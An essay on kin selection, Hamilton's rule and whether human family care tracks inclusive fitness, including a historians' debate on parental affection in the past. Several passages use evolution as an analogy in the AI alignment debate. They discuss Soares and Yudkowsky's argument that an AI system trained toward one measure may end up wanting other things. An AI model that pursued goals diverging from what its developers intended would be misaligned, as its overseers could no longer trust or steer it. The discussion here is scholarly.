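# Family care in humans as evidence that evolved motives track inclusive fitness

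## What kin selection predicts about human families

Kin selection is natural selection that acts on a trait through its effects on the relatives of whoever has it. Biologists use it to explain why animals so often help their kin even when doing so reduces their own chances of surviving or reproducing. In human families, parents feed children for fifteen or twenty years, grandmothers look after grandchildren, and brothers lend each other money that may never be repaid. If kin selection shaped the feelings behind this help, the help should follow a pattern, and researchers have spent half a century checking whether it does. The answer bears on how closely the motives that evolution produced in people match what evolution selected for. That question has lately come up in debates over the risks of artificial intelligence, where humans are the standard example of a mismatch.

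### How a gene for helping can spread

A gene variant becomes more common when its carriers leave more copies of it than the carriers of rival variants leave of theirs, usually by having offspring. By that reasoning, a variant that made its carriers give food away or run risks for others ought to die out. Biologists call such behaviour altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines it as behaviour that lowers the helper's own expected number of offspring and raises another organism's. The helper's intentions are irrelevant, so the definition can apply even to ants, which presumably have none.

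Parental care had never seemed puzzling, since it produces surviving offspring. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the biologist William Hamilton (1964) pointed out that natural selection can favor care between other relatives too. A mother's child and her full sister each have a one in two chance of carrying a copy of any given gene of hers. If a variant can spread by making mothers feed their children, it can also spread by making sisters feed each other, provided the help does enough good.

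How much is enough is the subject of Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a helping trait when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost, the average number of offspring the helper loses by helping. The benefit, *b*, is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, *r*, is the chance that the helper and recipient share a given gene by recent common descent.

Everyone carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Two full sisters have an even chance of having received the same copy from their mother, and an even chance of having received the same copy from their father. They therefore match on both copies a quarter of the time and on one copy half the time. Hamilton's *r* is the chance of matching on both plus half the chance of matching on one, so for full sisters it is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Half-sisters with the same mother can match on one copy at most, and do so half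 the time, so their *r* is 1/4.

| Relative | *r* | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | more than 1 |
| Parent, child, full sibling | 1/2 | more than 2 |
| Half-sibling, grandparent, grandchild, aunt, uncle, niece, nephew | 1/4 | more than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | more than 8 |
| First cousin's child | 1/16 | more than 16 |
| Spouse, stepchild, unrelated adopted child | about 0 | no amount, through kinship alone |

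A gene for helping can become more common only through the copies that helper and recipient share by common descent. Hamilton's algebra shows this by dividing the effect of any act of help into two parts. A fraction *r* of the extra reproduction consists of those shared copies. The remaining fraction, 1 − *r*, consists of other genes in the same proportions as in the population, so it makes the population bigger without changing any variant's share of it. This is why the fact that all humans share nearly all their DNA does not imply that everyone should help everyone, an inference that Dawkins (1979) lists among the common mistakes in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*.

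### A worked example

Suppose a woman sees a relative drowning, and each of them can expect to have two more children if she lives. A rescue attempt is certain to save the relative, who would otherwise die, but the rescuer has a 20 per cent chance of drowning. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 children, and the relative's expected gain is 2. Multiplied by relatedness, that gain (*rb*) is 1.0 for a sister and 0.5 for a niece, so kin selection favours rescuing either. For a first cousin it is only 0.25, so kin selection does not favour the rescue. When the two women have equal prospects and the rescue is sure to work, the largest risk worth running equals *r*, which is 50 per cent for a sister, 25 per cent for a niece and 12.5 per cent for a first cousin.

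If the sister is instead 42, with 0.2 further children to expect, and the niece is 15, with 2.5, the sister's *rb* falls to 0.1 and the niece's rises to about 0.6. At the same 20 per cent risk, the rule now favours saving the niece but not the sister, although the sister is twice as closely related. A fuller sum would count what the sister still does for the children she already has, which could easily reverse the result. If the rescuer is 65 and will have no more children, *c* is close to zero and the rule favours saving almost any relative. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, drew the same conclusion about animals past breeding, arguing that the slightest relatedness to their neighbours is enough to favour giving.

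Relatedness (*r*) is only one of the three quantities in Hamilton's rule, so the rule does not generally predict help in proportion to *r*. Even when relatives have equal need, the best division of help depends on how quickly its returns diminish. For example, a man might divide a fixed sum between a full brother and a half-brother who need it equally. If every pound does as much good as the last, he maximises his inclusive fitness by giving it all to the full brother. If returns diminish, the best division is the one at which *r* times the benefit of the last pound is the same for both brothers. If that benefit is inversely proportional to the amount already given, the full brother should receive twice as much as the half-brother, which matches their relatedness. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of that amount, the full brother should receive four times as much. Proportional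 giving is therefore a special case, and a study that finds another ratio has not refuted the theory.

### What the rule is about

Hamilton's rule is a condition for a trait to become more common in a population over generations. Individuals don't have to know the rule or calculate it. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, distinguishes it from two ideas often associated with it: kin selection, which is a process in nature, and inclusive fitness, which is a property of an individual.

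Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's measure of reproductive success from one organism's point of view. A woman's inclusive fitness is her own reproduction, excluding the effects of others' help or harm, plus her effects on her relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. If her help allows her sister to raise two children who would otherwise have died, she is credited with one, because her relatedness to her sister is one half. Her sister's other children add nothing, because they would have lived anyway. Hamilton showed that when individuals confer benefits on one another, average inclusive fitness in the population tends to rise. He concluded that each organism should come to behave as though it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness, whether or not it has that aim.

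Researchers have disputed the mathematics for years, though both sides accept that kin selection happens. Birch grants the critics that the most general version of the rule, in which *b* and *c* are statistical coefficients fitted to a whole population, is close to a tautology. He compares it to the statement that a candidate wins the American presidency if and only if she wins more than 269 electoral votes, which is true and helps organise one's thoughts but doesn't help forecast the result. He also grants that inclusive fitness makes strict sense only if the effects of different helpers simply add up. He thinks they approximately do when selection is weak, as Hamilton believed it to be when complex adaptations evolve. Van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) extends the rule to cases where the effects of helping are nonlinear. The commentary *Embracing the complexity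 of cooperation* describes the simplest of these, in which the left-hand side gains a second benefit term with its own relatedness coefficient. For families, this means that the thresholds in the table are good first approximations, but real behaviour is unlikely to switch on at exactly 4 or 8.

If the helper makes no calculations, something else must direct the help towards kin, often a simple habit that worked in ancestral conditions. Hamilton cites observations of seabirds as examples. Herring gulls, which nest on the ground, accept a strange chick placed among their own for two or three days after hatching. By the end of the first week, about when chicks begin to wander between nests, they drive it away. Sooty terns also nest on the ground, and learn to recognise their young within four days. Noddies nest in trees, where chicks stay put, and never learn to tell their own young from others.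 A noddy that feeds whatever chick it finds in its nest will nearly always be feeding its own offspring, without needing any concept of offspring. Cuckoos exploit habits like this. In people, the equivalent signs, such as having grown up in the same house, are called kinship cues.

Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, distinguish ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from proximate ones, which concern how it works. For example, an ultimate explanation of why mothers get up at night for crying babies is that ancestral women who did so left more surviving children. A proximate explanation mentions the sound of the crying, hormones, and love. Both can be true at once, and the ultimate explanation does not make the mother's love a pretence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of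 Philosophy reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that if looking after children well raises fitness, selection will favour parents who really care about their children, because they will probably do it better than parents who pretend to care.

Even if family behaviour fits Hamilton's rule well, we can't tell from the fit what motivates it. A father might love his daughter for herself, respond to cues that went with fatherhood in our evolutionary past, or care to some degree that she is his biological child. Any of these motives could produce much the same behaviour in an ordinary family.

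### The predictions for human families

Each of these holds only when the other quantities are equal.

- **Closeness.** People should give more costly help to closer relatives: more to children and full siblings than to half-siblings, nieces and grandchildren, and more to those than to cousins.
- **Certainty.** Where relatedness is in doubt, what counts is its average. A man whose chance of being a child's father is *p* has an expected relatedness to that child of *p*/2, so fathers and their kin should on average invest less than mothers and theirs. If *p* is low enough, his sister's children are closer kin to him than his wife's.
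- **Effect.** Help should go where it does most for the recipient's reproduction and costs the helper least. The age, health, need and prospects of both parties should matter as well as the family tree.
- **Conflict.** Relatives who share only some of their genes should disagree over how to divide things. By Hamilton's reckoning, taking from a full sibling pays if the taker can use more than half of what the sibling loses, and taking from a half-sibling pays if he can use more than a quarter. A parent is equally related to all her children, so each child should want a larger share than she is disposed to give, at weaning for instance.

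The prediction about closeness has the best support in other species. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) reports that social behaviour is associated with relatedness across a wide range of organisms, but that researchers have paid less attention to costs and benefits, which matter just as much. Humans also clearly tend to favour close kin. But people cooperate with strangers on a large scale, and some adopt unrelated children instead of having their own, which is hard to reconcile with any simple reading of Hamilton's rule.

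### Why family data are hard to read

Researchers can't assign babies to families at random, so most of the human evidence comes from surveys, censuses, court records and fieldwork. Suppose a survey finds that people give their siblings three times as many hours of help as they give their cousins. Kin selection would produce that difference, but so would several other things. Siblings mostly grew up together and may still live nearby, which makes it easier to help. Under custom, religion and often the law, people owe more to a sibling than to a cousin. Siblings also have decades in which to return a favour, so a person who helps only those likely to help back would favour close kin for reasons that have nothing to do with shared genes.

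Families also differ in ways that correlate with relatedness. A household with a stepchild has usually been through a death or a separation, and may be poorer or under more strain than one without. A child who gets a lot of attention and does well may have inherited from his parents whatever helped him do well. Researchers also usually have to use money, hours, visits or survival as measures, often in societies with contraception and pensions, whereas Hamilton's rule concerns offspring gained and lost under the conditions in which the motives evolved.

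Statistical adjustment helps with some of this, but it can also remove the effect under study. If two brothers help each other because they feel close, and they feel close because they grew up together, then closeness and a shared childhood may be how kin selection works in people. If relatedness has no further effect once both are held constant, that doesn't show that kin selection is irrelevant, because people may simply be responding to cues of relatedness. The same finding can support the evolutionary explanation, though it would count against the idea that people care about genetic relatedness beyond those cues.

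The more informative studies try to separate relatedness from the things that usually accompany it, such as living together or nearby. They compare full and half-siblings raised in the same home, stepchildren and genetic children of the same man, or maternal and paternal grandmothers who live equally far away. None of these comparisons controls for other differences as well as an experiment would. Half-siblings, for example, are usually further apart in age than full siblings, and a father's mother may get on badly with her daughter-in-law.

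## Three views of what family love shows

People who agree about how families behave can still disagree about their motives, and there are three main views. On the proxy view, parents love their children for the children's own sake. That love is a proxy for fitness because the two went together while it was evolving, and it works without anyone caring about fitness. On the tracking view, human motives have stayed so close to fitness, even in the modern world, that natural selection can be said to have largely succeeded. On the nurture view, people care for those they have fed, raised or lived with, and for those considered family by custom, whether or not they share genes.

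### People value proxies

The proxy view took shape in the 1980s, during a dispute among Darwinians. Many researchers were counting children to see whether people who followed some custom had more of them than people who didn't. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that this was the wrong thing to count. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built for a particular job, so calling something an adaptation is a claim about the past. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today. Fever may be one too, if it fights infection, but people with the highest fevers could easily have fewer children than people with none, because they were the ones who fell ill.

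He also denied that people have a general drive to reproduce. Robin Dunbar, who studies the social behaviour of primates, had suggested that varied social systems might all come from one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, applied in different circumstances. Symons compared a mind with only that rule to a chess program with only the rule "win", which would have no way to choose a move. A mother who can't bear to hear her baby cry will pick it up, but a mother whose only aim was to maximise her descendants couldn't tell from that aim whether to pick up the baby or go on digging for roots. By the time she could count her grandchildren, it would be too late to learn from her mistakes.

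The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides made the same case in 1992. Natural selection can't adjust a person's behaviour to the situation she is in. It acted on her ancestors over many generations and left her with mechanisms that now respond to whatever happens around her. Some of these pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. None, they thought, has fitness itself as its goal, and probably no computing system could. They concluded that organisms are adaptation executors, meaning that they act on motives that once raised fitness but don't aim at fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, took up the phrase in an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his work. He gives the example of human taste buds, which suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but which people now use in a world of cheap chocolate.

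None of this implies that families will generally do badly by Hamilton's standard. A simple motive can produce just what the rule favours, as the noddy's habit of feeding the chick in its nest does. Symons even repeats Tooby's remark that people can't have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because their numbers have grown so much. The argument does predict that the fit will fail wherever the world has changed in some respect on which a motive depends. Symons's example is the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who took up tobacco and cannabis only recently. An Efe smoker may walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, for a supply that lasts twelve hours. Heavy smokers forgo food and goods that they could have earned, and poorer men have more trouble finding wives. Anyone who thinks that people pursue fitness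 has to look for a hidden benefit in this behaviour, whereas the proxy view explains it by the drugs' effect on brains that evolved without them.

His other example is family size. People in industrial societies typically have far fewer children than they could, and they know this because they can see that some couples of ordinary means have very large families.

People first used the argument in the AI debate to warn that if humans ended up wanting things other than fitness, an AI system might also end up wanting things other than what it was trained for. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it towards some measure of good performance, roughly as selection adjusted human ancestors towards fitness. Some people objected that humans do love their children, so evolution must have produced motives fairly close to fitness. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,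 answered in 2022 by imagining two offers.

In one offer, a person's enjoyment of scenery and art would be replaced with a module that serves the same function by calculation, for example by leading the person to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If the loss would put off potential mates, the operation also makes the person more attractive, by just enough to compensate. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that anyone else's reluctance comes from counting future relatives. In the other offer, the person dies at once, and an entity made from the same atoms spreads the person's genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximiser could hardly get a better offer, but most people would presumably be horrified.

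These offers show that people value many things besides fitness, but not that they place no value on relatedness, because someone who valued it moderately, alongside art and staying alive, would turn both down. Soares claims only that people don't maximise inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He grants that they care very much about their children and sees no conflict between this and his claim. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since evolution would probably have found it already. He treats it as a separate and more controversial claim that the future would go badly if AI systems valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness.

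Soares and Yudkowsky went further in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people bent on spreading their genes would pay the banks. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. Between 1950 and 2023, births per woman fell in every region of the world, and they are now two or fewer in the most industrialised regions. People mostly compete for sex, fame and power, which are at best "messy proxies" for reproductive fitness. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that most people don't care about genetic fitness at all "in the deep sense". People care instead about friendship, love, family and children, and maybe about passing on some of their traits. They expect that many parents would welcome a treatment that replaced their children's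 DNA and kept them healthy. They allow that a handful of people may truly care about their genes, but suspect that some of them just want to beat the competition.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution selected humans for fitness and got creatures who value proxies for it. A proxy must have been correlated with fitness while the motive evolved, or selection wouldn't have favoured it, and in an ordinary family it may still be. A cruder version of the argument, which they don't make, says that human values are unrelated to fitness. If people's help rises and falls with relatedness, cost and benefit roughly as Hamilton's rule requires, the cruder version is false. Yudkowsky and Soares's version could still be true, since good proxies would produce the same pattern.

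Sperm banks and birth rates are also evidence only about how many children people try to have, not about how they divide their care among the relatives they already have. Selection could have left humans with motives that track fitness loosely in the first case and closely in the second. Before reliable contraception, desire for sex and love of the babies that followed would have kept up the number of children even if people had no wish for a large family. Nothing comparable would have ensured that people fed a daughter before a neighbour's child.

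### Motives largely track fitness

The first researchers to apply Hamilton's theory to human societies, in the 1970s, expected people's behaviour to serve their inclusive fitness quite generally. William Irons hypothesised that evolved tendencies cause human behaviour to take whatever form maximises inclusive fitness. The biologist Richard Alexander, whose work did much to start the school, was more guarded. He wrote in 1979, in a passage that Symons quotes, that culture obviously doesn't track the interests of the genes precisely, but that historically it does so "much more closely than we might have imagined". Members of the school firmly denied that anyone consciously strives for fitness, arguing that people do better at it when they are unaware of it.

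Much of their evidence came from counting offspring. Napoleon Chagnon reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who hadn't. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook collected figures on Tibetans who practised polyandry, in which several men share a wife, and concluded that in some conditions it raises fitness. Those conditions included landed estates, monasteries and taxes, none of which existed while human psychology was evolving. If customs that arose in such a setting still raise fitness, people seem to have some flexible way of finding out what helps them reproduce.

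Symons replied that such results don't support any particular account of the mind. People who step out of the way of lorries probably leave more descendants than people who don't, but we would learn little about eyesight or fear by counting their children. Saying that adaptive behaviour must come from something in the brain that produces adaptive behaviour is a tautology. He is right that offspring counts are a poor way to discover mechanisms, but Alexander's claim was about how closely behaviour follows fitness, and the counts are relevant to that. If behaviour regularly served fitness in conditions that no ancestor had met, that would be hard to explain on the proxy view, but Symons doubted that anyone had shown this.

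More recent defenders of the tracking view come from the AI debate, where "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, treats human evolution as an example of successful alignment rather than a warning. Measured by the number of copies of their genes, humans are by his estimate more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence usually broke the link between what creatures want and what spreads their genes, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and he knows of none.

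He argues that evolution gave humans many overlapping mechanisms that promote fitness, but he doesn't claim that most humans pursue it. Each mechanism fails in many individuals, but they rarely all fail together, so the population survives. One of them is a conscious wish for descendants, which he sees in the nobility's talk of bloodlines and legacies and in the command to be fruitful and multiply. If the other mechanisms failed too often, people with this wish would leave more children than others, and the genes behind it would spread.

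A critic who writes as TekhneMakre objected that selection favours variants that increase their share of the population, rather than large numbers, and that the two can conflict. For example, a variant might always give its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but gradually reduce everyone's offspring as it spreads, by up to 20 per cent. The variant would still take over, and a population that had been just replacing itself would then shrink by 16 per cent in each generation. Cannell answered that by this standard a variant that cut a species from a million to ten would get a perfect score as long as all ten survivors carried it. He added that, in any case, humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

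Hamilton's algebra supports the critic here, because only the fraction *r* of any extra births changes a variant's share of the population. The human population of eight billion is good evidence that people are skilled at finding food and staying alive, but it is hardly evidence that they favour their relatives, and even less evidence of why they do.

In their dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell and TekhneMakre moved on to individual motives. Cannell argued that a brain running on about 20 watts can't work out which acts would do most to spread its genes. The best design for it is a complicated collection of proxies, so a creature that pursues good proxies is already optimising for fitness as well as such a brain can. He cited men who pursue fitness hard by going to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, some of whom have committed serious crimes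 to do it. TekhneMakre thought such people very rare, and proposed testing whether a person would obviously have had more descendants if he had merely tried to. Many people would have, since few men show much interest in donating sperm and many couples who could raise children avoid having them. Even Elon Musk fails the test, given how many sperm donations he could make.

By then both accepted that brains pursue proxies for fitness, and their dispute was partly about whether to call that "optimising for fitness". TekhneMakre even came to doubt that evolution can have a goal for humans to be misaligned with. The remaining factual question is what people do when they can see their proxies leading them away from fitness.

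Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, reached a similar position by thinking about how brains learn. An animal that learns from reward gets better at whatever it finds rewarding. If it finds swimming towards predators rewarding, it will get better at that and be eaten. Nothing in the environment is labelled as a reward, so the animal's genes have to determine what it finds rewarding.

Miller illustrates this with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Their simulated creatures lived among food, predators and obstacles, and each had two neural networks. One selected actions and learned during the creature's life. The other, fixed by the creature's genes at birth, rated the creature's situation, and these ratings trained the first. In the early generations the ratings were mostly bad, so the creatures learned to do stupid things. After many generations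 of selection the ratings had improved, and the creatures quickly learned to do useful things. Parents could likewise inherit their delight in a thriving child and learn from it how to help the child thrive in local conditions.

Miller concludes that evolution has achieved a high degree of alignment between genes and brains, though through an enormous number of failures. He still told Soares that his argument was mostly right. Miller doesn't think that brains represent fitness at all. In his view, an animal that sought fitness in general would have to learn from results that come too late. Many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. The harm from mating with a sibling appears only in later generations, yet animals avoid it because selection has already weeded out the ones that didn't. Other animals could also easily manipulate a general fitness-seeker. He doubts that a shortage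 of computing power explains why brains don't represent fitness. Miller therefore accepts the proxy view of how motives work and much of the tracking view of how well they work, and these positions are consistent.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 post by peralice, makes the bolder claim that most people want there to be many future people who resemble them in body and behaviour. Since selection works on heritable traits, the post argues, this is the same as wanting their genes to spread, and by this standard humans are "(somewhat) aligned". It also isn't clear that a stronger desire for children would have produced more people, because it might have left less time for everything else, including the work that led to industry and the population explosion. Peralice adds that a genome can't reliably ensure that a child, whatever environment it grows up in, becomes an adult who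 wants something as abstract as the spread of its genes. If evolution could never have reliably produced such adults, their absence is weak evidence that it failed.

One reader replied that humans produce babies at a rate well above chance and well below the maximum, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. The way people treat their families is a better test of whether evolved motives track inclusive fitness than population size or people's hopes for posterity. A woman's hope that there will be plenty of people like her in a thousand years gives her no reason to help her niece before a stranger's daughter. Inclusive fitness does, because her niece is more likely to carry her particular gene variants.

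### Care follows nurture and culture

Kinship had been a central subject in anthropology for a century when biologists took an interest in it, and some anthropologists thought the biologists had misunderstood it. In *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976), Marshall Sahlins agreed that kinship was the right place to test the new theory of kin selection, but argued that the theory failed the test. In his view, no known society organises marriage, residence, family life or descent as the theory predicts.

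A society that traces descent through men, and in which wives move to their husbands' villages, illustrates his point. A man there may farm and fight alongside a second cousin in the male line, whose relatedness to him is 1/32, while his sister's children, at 1/4, belong to another village and another descent group. By relatedness alone, he should value help to her children eight times as highly as equal help to the cousin, but custom puts the cousin first. This mismatch is serious if people follow custom, but the rules of a descent group govern only part of what a man does. He may owe the cousin his labour at harvest, expecting the same in return, and still send his savings to his sister.

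Sahlins also thought that the theory demanded impossible arithmetic. He wrote that many of the world's languages have no words for fractions and that hunter-gatherers generally don't count beyond three, so he did not see how they could act on coefficients of relatedness. Animals would presumably find it even harder to work out that a first cousin counts for an eighth. Dawkins replied, in his paper on the misunderstandings of kin selection, that a snail's shell forms a logarithmic spiral without the snail calculating logarithms. An animal needs only a rule of thumb that gives roughly the right results.

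That answers the objection about fractions, but it makes the theory depend heavily on the rules of thumb, which have to pick out relatives in a human village as well as they do in a nest. Sahlins's point about residence is stronger here. If custom sends sisters away and brings distant cousins together, a habit of favouring whoever is nearby will favour the cousins over the sisters. Unless humans have better cues than proximity, their care will often go to people who are not close kin.

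Another anthropologist, David Schneider, questioned the idea of kinship itself in *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984). He argued that his colleagues had assumed that everyone shared their own societies' belief that blood makes people kin. Fieldwork in the New Guinea Highlands had already cast doubt on that assumption. L. L. Langness reported in 1964 that the Bena Bena don't necessarily live where they do because they are kin; instead they "become kinsmen because they reside there". Schneider asked whether the facts of reproduction have any priority over ecology, economy and demography, or are just another condition to which kinship systems must adapt.

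Sahlins returned to the subject in *What Kinship Is–And Is Not* (2013). A review at Allegra Lab summarizes his definition of kinship as a relationship that culture, not biology, determines. Critics complained that his evidence was what people say about kinship, which may have little to do with how they behave. Salazar takes a milder position in *Human Kinship and the Reproduction of Sameness*. He writes that nobody doubts that kinship has something to do with reproduction. But the biology of kinship seems to be much the same in humans as in any other sexually reproducing species, so it can't fully explain human kinship. Anthropologists call the remainder "social" kinship.

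Maximilian Holland tried to reconcile the two disciplines in *Social Bonding and Nurture Kinship* (2012). A tendency to help can evolve by kin selection only if helpers and recipients have generally shared genes, but it can still operate when a particular helper and recipient are unrelated. Hamilton himself had noted that an animal might do well enough by being more generous near its home. Holland thinks many researchers forgot this and assumed that organisms must have evolved to detect their relatives and favour them.

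Holland reviewed research on apes, humans and the monkeys of Africa and Asia to find out what guides care in practice. Their young stay with the mother for a long time, and in many of the monkeys females remain for life in the group where they were born. An infant therefore grows up among its mother's relatives, and familiarity is a good guide to kinship. Females sometimes adopt other females' infants, and an infant will attach itself to anyone who responds to it. Siblings become close through the mother who looks after them both. For humans, Holland drew on the attachment theory of the psychiatrist John Bowlby, which explains an infant's bonds by the care it receives and how readily its carers respond. Holland suggests that food, warmth, comfort and a safe place to sleep create the bond, and he finds the same emphasis on feeding and care in anthropologists' accounts of many societies.

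This account of the mechanism is close to the proxy view, since being raised together is a kinship cue in the evolutionary psychologist's sense. The two views differ over how many other cues people respond to. An evolutionary psychologist would also expect people to respond to signs of a wife's infidelity or a child's poor health, if ancestors who did so left more descendants. Holland thinks it is wrong, both in theory and in fact, to say that organisms have evolved to cooperate with genetic relatives as such. The primate adoptions support him only in part. They show that an unrelated infant can trigger maternal care, as a cuckoo's chick does in its host, but an animal may discriminate in one situation and not in another, as herring gulls do with strange chicks.

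### Where the views part

Sahlins and Holland disagree about a good deal, as do Alexander and Cannell, so the predictions below follow from a fairly pure form of each view.

| Question | Proxy view | Tracking view | Nurture view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is parental love universal? | Yes, as a motive common to the species, though its strength varies with circumstances | Yes, but parents hold back where care would do little for their fitness | The capacity to bond is universal; who bonds with whom depends on custom and on who gives the care |
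| Does help follow relatedness when the cost is high? | Yes, where the old cues still pick out kin | Yes, in new conditions as well as old ones | Only as far as relatives have lived together or custom obliges them |
| Does care follow certainty of paternity and a child's prospects? | Yes, if ancestral parents could perceive signs of them | Yes, and people also use new sources of information | Not much, beyond what local rules prescribe |
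| Which cues govern care? | Signs that were reliable in the past | Those signs, plus whatever people learn about descent | Feeding, living together and locally recognised kinship |
| What do people do when cue and gene come apart? | Their feelings follow the cue | They adjust, at least in part, once they know | Their feelings follow nurture; the news matters where custom values blood |

How much the helper gives up matters because small favours have little effect on fitness. Selection hardly affects whether a man lends his ladder to a cousin or to a friend, so custom and convenience can decide. But a tendency to give up a year's income or risk death for the wrong person would have reduced his ancestors' fitness much more. Evidence that people divide small gifts by custom would therefore count little against either evolutionary view, while evidence that they risk their lives as readily for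 distant cousins as for brothers would count against both. Comparisons between people who grew up in the same home are a stronger test of the nurture view. If people make much greater sacrifices for a full brother than for a stepbrother who arrived as a baby, living together doesn't fully explain whom they help, though the family's own idea of who counts as a real brother might still be part of the explanation.

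All three views can accommodate a surprising range of results, even in cases where the cues of kinship are present but the genetic tie is not. Suppose a man discovers that a boy he has raised for ten years isn't his biological son, and his affection cools. On the tracking view, he has corrected an error. A defender of the proxy view can answer that news of a wife's infidelity is itself an ancient cue, which triggers jealousy without any thought of genes. A defender of the nurture view can say that the man's society taught him to mind. If his affection doesn't change, that fits the proxy and nurture views more naturally, but it could also mean that ten years of attachment outweigh a real concern about descent. It would help to find cases in which people learn that a child isn't biologically theirs but nobody has been unfaithful, such as when a hospital mixes up babies.

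These cases also bear on a view between the proxy and tracking views, which is that people partly value relatedness itself. Someone with this value loves a child for its own sake and for their shared history, but also cares somewhat that the child is a genetic relative. Such a person would refuse both of Soares's offers, use contraception and never visit a sperm bank. This is compatible with his claim that people aren't fitness maximisers. But if many people are like this, it is harder to argue that most care only about proxies.

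## Whether parents in the past loved their children

All three views assume that parents generally love their children, but differ over what that love responds to. In the 1960s and 1970s, several historians questioned this assumption, arguing that for most of European history parents were distant, harsh or indifferent, and that devoted parents appeared only in the last few centuries. If they were right, kin selection can't explain parental love, because natural selection needs far longer than a few centuries to produce a new emotion.

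### The case for indifference

The French historian Philippe Ariès started the argument in 1960 with a book known in English as *Centuries of Childhood*. He held that medieval society had no concept of childhood, and that children joined the adult world at about seven, once they could manage without a mother or nurse. Much of his evidence came from art. He wrote that artists didn't try to portray childhood before the twelfth century, and that families later saw no reason to keep a picture of a child who had died. He thought this was partly because so many children died that parents had little reason to become very attached to one.

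Edward Shorter went further in 1975, writing that "Good mothering is an invention of modernization". He said that mothers in traditional societies were indifferent to the happiness of children under two. By his account, they left babies at foundling homes or sent them to wet-nurses, women paid to breast-feed them. They called a baby "it", and if it died they stayed away from the funeral and gave its name to the next one. Lawrence Stone argued in 1977 that English parents were largely unmoved by the death of an infant until the mid-seventeenth century, when affection began to spread from the prosperous middle classes. According to the Folger Shakespeare Library's *How much has parenting actually changed since Shakespeare’s time?* (2017), Stone even suggested that women of the period lacked a maternal instinct.

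The bleakest account is Lloyd deMause's *The Evolution of Childhood* (1974), which describes the history of childhood as a "nightmare". He collected reports of parents who killed their children, sold them or handed them over as hostages. He found accounts of the lives of seventy children born before the eighteenth century, and adults had beaten all but one of them.

Yet deMause states that these parents loved their children, but he thought they lacked the maturity to see a child as a separate person. He quotes a father named Morelli, who reproached himself in about 1400 after his son's death: "You loved him but never used your love to make him happy". Beatings are also poor evidence of indifference. In a study of Nottingham families published in 1976, John and Elizabeth Newson found that three-quarters of the children had been hit with an implement, or threatened with one, by the age of seven.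 Shorter, too, accepted that a "residual affection" had always existed, and argued mainly that infants used to rank low among a mother's priorities.

Ariès warned against confusing the idea of childhood with affection for children. By the idea of childhood he meant an awareness of what makes a child different from an adult. Leites (1986) explains that Ariès was denying that the Middle Ages had a special world for children, closed off from what adults did and knew. Stanbridge, in *Childhood as cognition, or taking Ariès at his word*, describes how many medievalists thought Ariès was accusing medieval parents of coldness and set out to defend them. He had partly invited this reading, because his remark about the death rate does concern attachment. But parents could lack this idea of childhood and still love their children. They might set six-year-olds to mind the geese and dress them like adults,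 and still grieve when one died.

Only the claim about affection matters for kin selection, which makes no prediction about toys or children's clothes.

### Whether frequent deaths prevented attachment

In medieval England about 25 per cent of children died in their first year and another 15 per cent by the age of ten, according to Samuel Hughes's Works in Progress article *Did medieval people love their children*, which is based on the historian Nicholas Orme's *Medieval Children*. Stone argued that parents who expected such losses held back their feelings, and that the resulting neglect killed still more infants.

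The most thorough reply came from the historian Linda Pollock in her doctoral thesis, *The Forgotten Children* (Pollock 1981), the basis of her 1983 book *Forgotten Children*. She asks why, if deaths caused indifference, the indifference didn't last as long as the deaths did. She cites E. A. Wrigley's figures for one English parish, where 120 to 140 of every thousand babies died in infancy between 1538 and 1599. The figure rose to between 162 and 203 in the first half of the eighteenth century, then fell to between 122 and 153 from 1750 to 1837. A baby's chances of surviving infancy there were therefore about the same under Elizabeth I as around 1800, although parents' feelings had supposedly been transformed in between.

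One parish can't settle the matter, and Stone had his own figures showing that deaths before the age of two fell from 60 per cent of baptisms in 1730–49 to 23 per cent in 1810–29. He thought the fall was too large to be due to inoculation and better food alone, and partly credited more attentive parents. But attentive parents lost many babies too. In the eighteenth-century Chesapeake colonies of Virginia and Maryland, most mothers probably breast-fed their own children, and parents worried about weaning and teething, yet infant mortality remained high.

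The argument from mortality also has a problem on evolutionary grounds. Ancestral infants presumably died often too, and a mother who withheld care until a child was out of danger would have made its death more likely. Selection might favour withholding care from a particular baby with little chance of surviving, but it would hardly favour indifference to babies in general.

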